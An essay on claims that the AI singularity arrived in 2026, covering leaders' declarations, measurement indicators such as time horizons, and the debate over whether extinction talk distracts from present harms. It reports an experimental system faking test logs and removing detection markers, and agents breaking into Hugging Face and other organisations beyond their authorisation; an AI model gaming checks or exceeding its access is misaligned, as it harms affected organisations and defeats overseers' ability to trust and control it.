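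A reader's comment under the essay gives a mathematical example. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The chance is 1 in 20 on every roll, so the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs arrived like this, a perfectly rational forecaster would expect the same wait the day before AGI as decades earlier. Progress in AI is not entirely like this, because researchers can measure how much each new model has improved. But if AGI needs an unknown number of new ideas, researchers may learn little from these improvements about how many ideas are left.

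Yudkowsky also once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new method scored about 70 percent on the schemas, and language models passed 90 percent within a few years. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers who could hardly say what was impossible in two years had no good basis for saying that AGI was decades away. His conclusion is fair, but it is equally hard for them to say that AGI is near.

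In the essay, Yudkowsky expected that until very near the end, embarrassment would stop respectable people from saying AGI was close. But in 2026, heads of large companies said on podcasts and social media that the singularity had arrived, and they didn't seem embarrassed. He was right that people would keep disagreeing about it.

Yudkowsky wanted people to start work on AI safety without waiting for a signal. This advice doesn't help them decide how much to do in any particular year, because the same reasoning applied in 1965 and will apply until AGI arrives. More helpfully, he says that anyone who thinks it is too early to act should have a schedule of what to do and when. Another reader notes that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Although AI will never provide an undeniable signal, perhaps society could agree on a somewhat arbitrary one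 and train people to respond to it.

### The declarations of 2026

People were already declaring in 2026 that the singularity had begun. The table gives the claims of four technology leaders. The dates up to July come from Shivam's article *AI singularity explained* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 20 May | "in the foothills of the singularity" | It is close, and today's AI agents are a dress rehearsal |
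| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | It has arrived |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 25 July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | It has arrived and will be very good for the world |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 17 October | "The singularity is here" | It has begun, and all of science will speed up |

Hassabis made the weakest claim, because being in the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead. Musk had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His July post responded to news of recent AI advances, including the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Altman spoke on a podcast a few days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment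 at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the most detailed case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok, and published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a time when AI makes science and technology advance so fast that people struggle to keep up, and said that the evidence of 2026 had convinced him it had begun. He cited AI systems that had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, often supplying the core insights. Researchers had also used AI to design viruses from scratch and find possible new drugs. AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment, which would let researchers automate experiments.

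These examples show AI contributing to science, but Clark's definition requires science as a whole to move faster, and he presents that mostly as a forecast for the coming years. For half a century, he says, the number of researchers has grown while each has become less productive. If the singularity has begun in his sense, he suggests, economists should be able to measure a reversal of that trend.

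Most of the researchers who responded to Altman in July disagreed with him. Shivam reports several of their comments to Business Insider. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached. He pointed out that Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI might do a "significant fraction" of his company's research. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's models do not keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day at work.

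Russell's objection is persuasive because it uses Altman's own timetable. If AI will not do a large part of OpenAI's research until 2028, Good's feedback loop was not complete in July 2026. Altman could answer that he had something more gradual in mind than Good did, but he would then need to explain what he meant.

Marcus, who had checked AI against several definitions of the singularity and found that it met none, added that people can still switch the machines off and that greed is the main reason they don't. Someone at OpenAI had started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Marcus thought ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said OpenAI's models were instead pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to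 shut them down.

Marcus and Jackson are right that this attack could be stopped, but being able to switch off a machine is of limited use until somebody notices that it needs switching off. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days, and the models had also gained a foothold outside OpenAI's own systems. The writer James Barrat, who had long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and said the attack showed that AI had already "slipped from our control".

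Not all industry leaders did. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that he thought AGI had effectively been achieved, but later dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". Axios reports that the industry has not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

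Russell, Marcus and Jackson reached their conclusions without hindsight, by choosing a definition or a condition and checking whether the facts of July 2026 met it. That is hard to reconcile with Anil Seth's claim, in Live Science, that people will be able to identify the singularity only in retrospect. If Seth is right, neither Altman's claim that it has begun nor Marcus's denial can be confirmed yet.

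The argument continued on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later, Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". He did not say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that we apparently have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

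Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was more careful on the same day, writing that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* said the proof was still unverified. Even if the proof is correct, it is the kind of evidence that Yudkowsky said people would dispute. An enthusiast can call it superintelligence, and a sceptic can reply that machines are good at mathematics but still can't drive.

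### A gentle singularity

Altman had made a similar claim a year earlier, in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* reports. He added that the world so far seemed less strange than people might have expected. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman expected a gradual transformation in which people get used to each new ability.

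Vinge described almost the opposite. He thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers responsible. Afterwards, people would have to discard their old models of the world. If a family can still sensibly plan a mortgage and a government can still forecast its tax revenue, Vinge's singularity has not happened, but Altman's could already be under way, because he expects daily life to seem normal at first.

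Altman's version is therefore much harder to disprove. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. And if crossing the event horizon feels like nothing, as in Bostrom's comparison, Altman could not have noticed it from the inside and would have needed some kind of calculation to know he was past it.

Altman's essay was more cautious than his podcast remark. Shivam notes that it described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished this from an AI system that updates its code entirely on its own. Experimental systems were already doing some of that in 2025. One, the Darwin Gödel Machine, changed its own code to become better at programming. Fortune (2025) reports that it sometimes faked the logs of its tests. When its makers tried to train it out of doing this, it sometimes removed the markers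 they used to detect the faking. The researchers caught the cheating without hindsight because they had already set up a complete record of the changes, which the system could not alter.

### Indicators fixed in advance

Defenders can do something similar for AI progress as a whole by saying in advance which measurements would show that a singularity was starting. Then nobody has to rely on how the world feels. This also answers Seth, who observes that an exponential curve always looks flat behind us and steep ahead. His point is a good reason to distrust our impressions, but people can measure whether the doubling time is getting shorter while the acceleration is happening.

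METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provides the best-known measurement of this kind. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Shivam reports that the time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is about a 180-fold increase in roughly 23 months, or one doubling about every three months.

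METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a similar figure, 89 days, for the period since 2024. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. These estimates cover different models and success rates, but they all show faster growth than before.

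METR's tests became too easy just as people most wanted the results. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that one new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 might both complete nearly every task in the set. To tell them apart, METR needs much longer tasks, and skilled people have to spend days or weeks doing each one to establish how long it takes.

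Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best models' scores had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year. The best score later rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. On this index, progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at much the same pace, whereas an intelligence explosion should make it speed up repeatedly. This steady pace also counts against Vinge's version, since extending the 2025 trend by a year would have predicted the 2026 score quite well.

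Other indicators are easier to find but harder to interpret. Shivam cites Forbes figures on how often companies release new models. The gaps between Anthropic's major models fell from 444 days to 186 and then 73, so each was about 40 percent as long as the one before. If that had continued, all the later gaps would have added up to less than 50 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models in that time. In fact, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026. Companies also choose version names for marketing reasons, so shorter gaps need not mean faster progress.

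A model can get more than one score on the same test of unfamiliar problems, depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an AI system can teach itself new skills, and people score close to 100 percent. The best model scored 30.2 percent on 24 July 2026, according to Live Science. Six weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that included features OpenAI had designed. Someone who had set a warning threshold at 90 percent would have had to decide which score counted.

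To detect an intelligence explosion directly, researchers need to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This threshold is demanding because research has many steps. If AI instantly did a fraction p of the work that currently determines how long research takes, and people did the rest at their old speed, the pace would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). AI would have to do half of that work to double the pace.

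Impressive results on one part of the job are therefore weak evidence that the threshold is close. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made some training code run about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person made it run about four times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents achieved 97 percent of the possible improvement on a safety research problem, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the rules for scoring it. Anthropic added that its models are still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

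The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models can improve rapidly on tests of coding and mathematics while getting little better at the work that would produce their successors. That would be evidence that the feedback loop on which Good's argument depends is still weak, and more direct evidence than test scores provide.

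### How long a speed-up stays hidden

Even with good indicators, researchers need time to tell a real acceleration from an error in measurement. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon has been doubling every seven months. Then the doubling time suddenly falls to four months. After t months, the ratio between the new path and the old one is

2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/7) = 2^(3t/28)

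| Months since the change | Horizon on the old path (hours) | Horizon on the new path (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 64 | 5.9 |

METR's estimates for individual models are rough. In one case, the upper end of its error margin was about 2.3 times its best estimate. With an error that large, a single result would not clearly separate the two paths until about eleven months after the change, when the best system could already do tasks nearly seven times as long as at the start. Researchers who tested several models would probably notice earlier, because some of the errors in the estimates would cancel out. Errors shared by all the estimates would remain. For example, every model would score too high if the test tasks happened to suit AI unusually well.

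Epoch's result had a longer delay, as Epoch dated the change of pace to April 2024 using data that ran until December 2025, twenty months later. Epoch might have found the change sooner if it had looked sooner, but with fewer results it would have been less sure. So critics are right that people recognise an acceleration partly in retrospect, but a delay of one or two years is much shorter than the centuries in Shalizi's example or the many generations in Kelly's.

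Whether a year is short enough depends on how fast events move. Suppose growth is hyperbolic instead, with a first doubling of seven months and each later one taking half as long as the last. The formula then reaches infinity after 14 months, but it takes about twelve months to get 2.3 times ahead of a steady doubling every seven months. Physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite, but people relying on this measurement would have less than two months between a clear signal and the fastest part of the explosion. The retrospect objection is therefore stronger against the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky feared than against a slow one.

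Faster progress also makes a change in pace easier to detect. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, then after about five months the best system's horizon is 2.3 times as long as it would have been on the old trend. But by then it is also more than five times as long as when the change began. Even Anthropic, which has better access to its own models and research records than any outsider, was sometimes slow to notice such acceleration.

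People can make up for some of this delay by deciding beforehand what they will do at each reading and by setting the thresholds well below the level they fear. For example, a company worried about the pace of research doubling could commit to calling in outside evaluators when two separate measures show a rise of 30 percent. Some of those readings would be false alarms, so the company would also have to decide how many it could tolerate.

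## Does talk of the singularity draw attention from present harms?

Critics say that when officials spend time preparing for a takeoff, they have less time to help people whom AI is already harming, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic supervision or women whose faces appear in fake pornography. This is a claim about cause and effect, so deciding whether a singularity is coming is not enough to settle it.

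### From paradise to extinction

In 2008, Nordmann complained that the promise of an almost magical transformation of human life diverted public debate from the moral problems that technology was already raising. For instance, some people worried that the "lab on a chip" would soon let doctors warn patients of diseases nobody could cure, although the chips were nowhere near doing so.

Others worried about dangers unrelated to AI. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, thought the singularity distracted people from climate change and bioterrorism. He asked readers to suppose that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century, and to imagine how people could misuse it. These readers would soon want to stop the research, although nobody had shown that the invention was likely.

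The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about a different danger: that people were handing control, one sensible step at a time, to machines that cannot think. He made this argument in a 2015 Edge essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and satellite navigation locates a car better than its driver can. If a program diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it invites a malpractice suit. People may then lose the skills they no longer practise, and trust the machines with decisions far beyond their competence. His 2017 book, quoted by Philosophy Break, describes such scenarios as less dramatic than enslavement by superintelligent machines but much more likely. Shortly before his death in 2024, he answered the idea of a machine takeover with "Yawn!", according to The Spectator Australia's *Daniel Dennett's last interview*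 (2024). He was far more worried about fake people, because the interviewer on his screen could have been talking to a computer-generated Dennett.

The argument changed in 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors replied in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and they blamed longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch defines as the idea that far-future effects should outweigh present concerns in decisions. In June, an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".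 In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes the editorial's charge that the warnings worked like a magician's sleight of hand.

By 2025, critics were saying much the same about a far larger industry. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that three or four companies had gathered unprecedented power while "public conversation is diverted toward science-fiction scenarios". He also borrows the phrase "epistemic extortion" from Shoshana Zuboff, who studies how companies profit from personal data. It means persuading people to accept present harms to avoid a later apocalypse.

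Nordmann's argument therefore concerns promises, while Whittaker's concerns warnings, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. A promise of paradise can make a present problem look temporary. If a superintelligence will soon solve climate change, for example, there seems little point in limiting the electricity that data centres use today. A warning of extinction may get just as much news coverage, but it gives viewers a reason to distrust AI companies and want them regulated. Nearly all the research on distraction concerns warnings, so Nordmann's argument remains largely untested.

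### Which harms?

Critics usually have several harms in mind. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* adds environmental damage to the problems that Gebru and her co-authors named.

| Harm | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of workers | People develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI models | DAIR |
| Use of other people's work | Companies profit from art they did not pay for | DAIR |
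| Surveillance | Software dictates the movements of Amazon warehouse workers | O’Sullivan |
| Pollution | Elon Musk's AI company emits nitrogen oxides in a working-class, largely Black community in Memphis | O’Sullivan |
| Water use | A medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for cooling | Oxford Internet Institute |
| Concentration of power | Four firms control 90 percent of computing power | El Louadi |

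Calling all of these harms "present" and everything else "speculative" is too simple. El Louadi sorts risks into two levels, with observable harms above speculative ones. He puts job losses on the observable level and gives their current impact as more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that is a forecast about jobs people may lose later. Dennett's worry that people will forget how to think for themselves was also largely a prediction. El Louadi's observable level still includes many victims whom a journalist could interview today, which is a good reason to give their cases weight.

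### Four alleged effects

Few of the critics explained how the distraction was supposed to work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.
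2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from addressing those harms.

They then asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract people? |
|---|---|---|---|
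| Hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate the debate | In part | Probably not | It could |
| Companies frame debate around the future | Little evidence | Little evidence | To some extent |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than researchers' alarm does, since ChatGPT could have excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. On the industry's influence over policy, they point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the best-known statement on extinction, and that rich industries have always had such influence. Tobacco and energy executives gained influence while playing down the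 dangers of their products.

The comparison with tobacco supports their point about power, but it doesn't explain why the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that their products might cause human extinction, when cigarette makers denied that smoking killed people. Critics can answer that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to discuss.

Swoboda and colleagues found few signs that companies steer the conversation towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, because the embarrassment was immediate. That year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to draw attention to a possible catastrophe would be unlikely to silence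 employees who were worried about it.

The second premise depends on whether attention is limited. Suppose a newspaper used to print ten articles about AI each month, six of them about present harms, and now prints forty, twelve of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share has fallen from 60 to 30 percent. If the extra thirty articles replaced sports reports, nobody concerned about biased hiring software has lost anything. But if legislators have time to read only ten of these articles a month, they now see about three on present harms instead of six.

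Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that worry about one risk of a technology can draw attention to others. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from a model's training data could reduce discrimination without making the model easier to control. Overall, they conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation whose letter Gebru and her co-authors attacked. This does not make the paper's reasoning wrong, and anyone can check its examples. But the paper tests the critics' claim mostly with counterexamples, and a few cases in which politicians or companies dealt with present harms cannot show how many other harms they ignored.

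### What readers did with the headlines

A better test for distraction is to warn some people about extinction and not others, then compare the two groups' concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

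One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. They then asked participants whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

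The table shows how the warnings of extinction changed the answers. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would have passed the usual 5 percent threshold by luck even if none were true.

| What participants judged | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
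|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

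The warnings made people more worried about extinction but mostly did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they made people more worried about these harms too. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how serious people judged immediate harms would be in the second experiment, held in May. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in the third experiment, which showed a rise of 0.11 points with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. That result implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. This range excludes a fall as large as the one in May, at least for Americans who answered all the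 questions. In May, half the participants were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each type instead of all of them. One of these differences may explain the conflicting results, or the fall may have been due to chance.

The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments cannot support a claim that broad. Reading five headlines is very different from hearing about extinction every week for three years. Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. Some participants did rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the published article focuses on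 the separate ratings.

The experiments show that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. Whittaker and the editors of Nature were more concerned about distraction among companies, regulators and governments, and nobody has run a similar experiment on those groups.

### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues also relied on data that Grunewald collected in 2023, after extinction became a popular topic that spring. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign against present harms, and grants to their organisations. He also made a comparison with environmentalism.

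Campaigners gained followers at least as fast as before, and their organisations raised more money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on efforts that address present harms.

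Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in fourteen other search topics. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk, while interest in copyright fell by the same amount. A rise of that size would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. He treated copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion, but he also estimated a small fall for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero.

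All these figures are hard to interpret because ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI. Searches for AI ethics rose in 2023, but they might have risen more if newspapers had not mentioned extinction. Grunewald tried to allow for this by including general interest in AI in his model, and he acknowledged that other causes could still distort the result. His data on grants has a further problem, because foundations often take months to decide and may have chosen the recipients before the public mood changed.

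Grunewald suspected that some conservationists resent the attention that climate change receives, and that they argue about it less than people argue about AI only because nearly everyone in their field agrees that climate change is serious. Defenders sometimes remark that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from overfishing, but his comparison supports them less than they might hope. He came to think that the two sides of the AI debate should argue about how large each risk is, since agreement on that would remove most of the quarrel about distraction. Such agreement would settle how people ought to divide their attention, but not whether talk of extinction has already changed how they divide it.

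### What governments have done

O'Sullivan makes the strongest recent claim about governments. He says that political energy in several countries "clusters around future, speculative systems" while workers depend on outdated laws for protection. His American example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same order as evidence that politicians had not forgotten bias, fraud and job losses. Both descriptions are accurate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 on the grounds that it hindered innovation, ending its protections against both present and future dangers.

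The evidence for O'Sullivan's view is stronger in Britain, where the government set up an institute to study extreme risks from advanced AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit also dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with discrimination and misinformation. That explanation is reasonable if those bodies and governments do deal with these problems.

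The European Union's AI Act is an important test because it covers both kinds of danger. Its "high-risk" rules apply to AI that helps employers choose staff, banks judge borrowers or police assess suspects, which are among the uses that critics worry about most. Companies were due to start complying in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and some of them to August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

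None of those reasons involves superintelligence. However, the EU's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the amendment left most of them in place. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a program must therefore wait longer for protection than people who fear a catastrophe from the largest models. This fits O'Sullivan's description of where the political energy goes, but lobbying and slow standards committees explain the delay better than a fascination with the future. European legislators did act quickly on other present harms. From December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

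American legislators have worked on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues used that veto as evidence against the distraction argument, but a year later Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In October 2025 he vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to dismiss workers, and legislators took up the idea again in 2026. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York's rules for developers of advanced models take effect in January 2027.

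The White House accord of September 2026 resembles what critics had predicted, because executives helped write rules for themselves and the subject was superintelligence. Six technology companies agreed with Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported the agreement under the title *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and nobody can enforce it in court. But Trump had resisted binding rules of any kind, so it is hard to believe that he would have passed a law on biased hiring software if superintelligence had not been the subject.

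Later that autumn, some politicians did put future risks first. Common Dreams reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called it the "top priority in Congress" to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If Congress followed her advice literally, it would address the concerns of workers and artists only afterwards. But a pause would also slow the construction of data centres and the spread of more powerful surveillance, so some of those people might welcome it.

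The laws of 2025 and 2026 therefore give little support to the claim that legislators neglect present harms because they are thinking about extinction. When a measure against present harms failed or came late, the stated reason was usually cost, competition or innovation. But O'Sullivan gives critics a good reply by arguing that talk of AGI may itself make governments reluctant to hold back their national champions. That harm would still come from talk of the singularity, but more from its promise of power than from its warning of extinction.

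### When agents enter real systems

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into the computers of real organisations during tests. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

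These incidents make it harder to sort harms into present and future. In November 2025, El Louadi listed machines pursuing goals against human wishes as a speculative risk with no observed impact. Eight months later, a company had to clean up after something that at least resembled it. The agents were not superintelligent and did not threaten humanity, but they pursued a goal by means their makers had not authorised. Defenders had warned about that for years, when few people outside their circle took it seriously.

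The incidents also fit the critics' argument. Dennett had feared clueless machines with too much authority, and ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* says AI needs "no ambitions of its own" to do major harm if somebody gives an unreliable system access and too little oversight. By this account, the main lesson of July is that a company ran a dangerous test carelessly. The journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, likewise blames the businessmen behind AI more than the technology. Gebru and her co-authors argued in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders of a system.

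Both sides can therefore demand that companies contain their agents, report escapes promptly and pay for the damage. But better containment would not help a data worker with post-traumatic stress or residents living beside a polluting data centre. If the attacks lead governments to spend more on cybersecurity and nothing on working conditions, critics could fairly say that the distraction continues in a new form.

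The effort to build superintelligence can also cause harm before any superintelligence exists. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, does not expect anyone to succeed but blames the attempt for reckless experiments with large language models. The fumes from the data centre in Memphis are another example, because residents breathe them whether or not its machines ever become superintelligent. A reporter explaining why the data centre is there has to mention what its owner hopes to build.

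### Measures that serve both concerns

Several researchers have tried to reconcile the two sides. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that decisions made now can limit people's later choices. Price repeats this point in his reply to Nature. For example, a government that learns to inspect the software courts and hospitals use today will have inspectors and legal powers when more capable systems arrive. It may find it hard to end companies' secrecy about their models if it has allowed it for a decade.

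Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, adds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. Price thinks Nature's editors dismissed leading scientists' warnings without the expertise to be sure the warnings were wrong.

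This is a sound reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't solve the problem that King and colleagues raised about Roache's cave rescue. When there are too few rescuers, somebody has to decide whom to look for first.

Jess Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, who later worked with Swoboda, proposed in 2020 that people stop dividing the field into "near-term" and "long-term". They pointed out that the labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The attack on Hugging Face shows why it is useful to separate these questions. It involved existing models and certain, immediate damage of moderate size, but it also provided evidence about what more capable models might do, so neither label fully describes it.

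Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more political suggestion in 2021. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose a bill requires companies to report serious failures of their AI systems to a regulator. One supporter wants to find out how often the systems discriminate, and another wants early signs that people are losing control of them. Both can vote for the bill without agreeing about the singularity.

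Other proposals might also reduce both present harms and future risks. In their 2023 Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that solving current problems could help prevent extinction. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu recommends limiting the concentration of wealth in big technology companies. Critics want this for its own sake, and it might also weaken the race to build more powerful systems.

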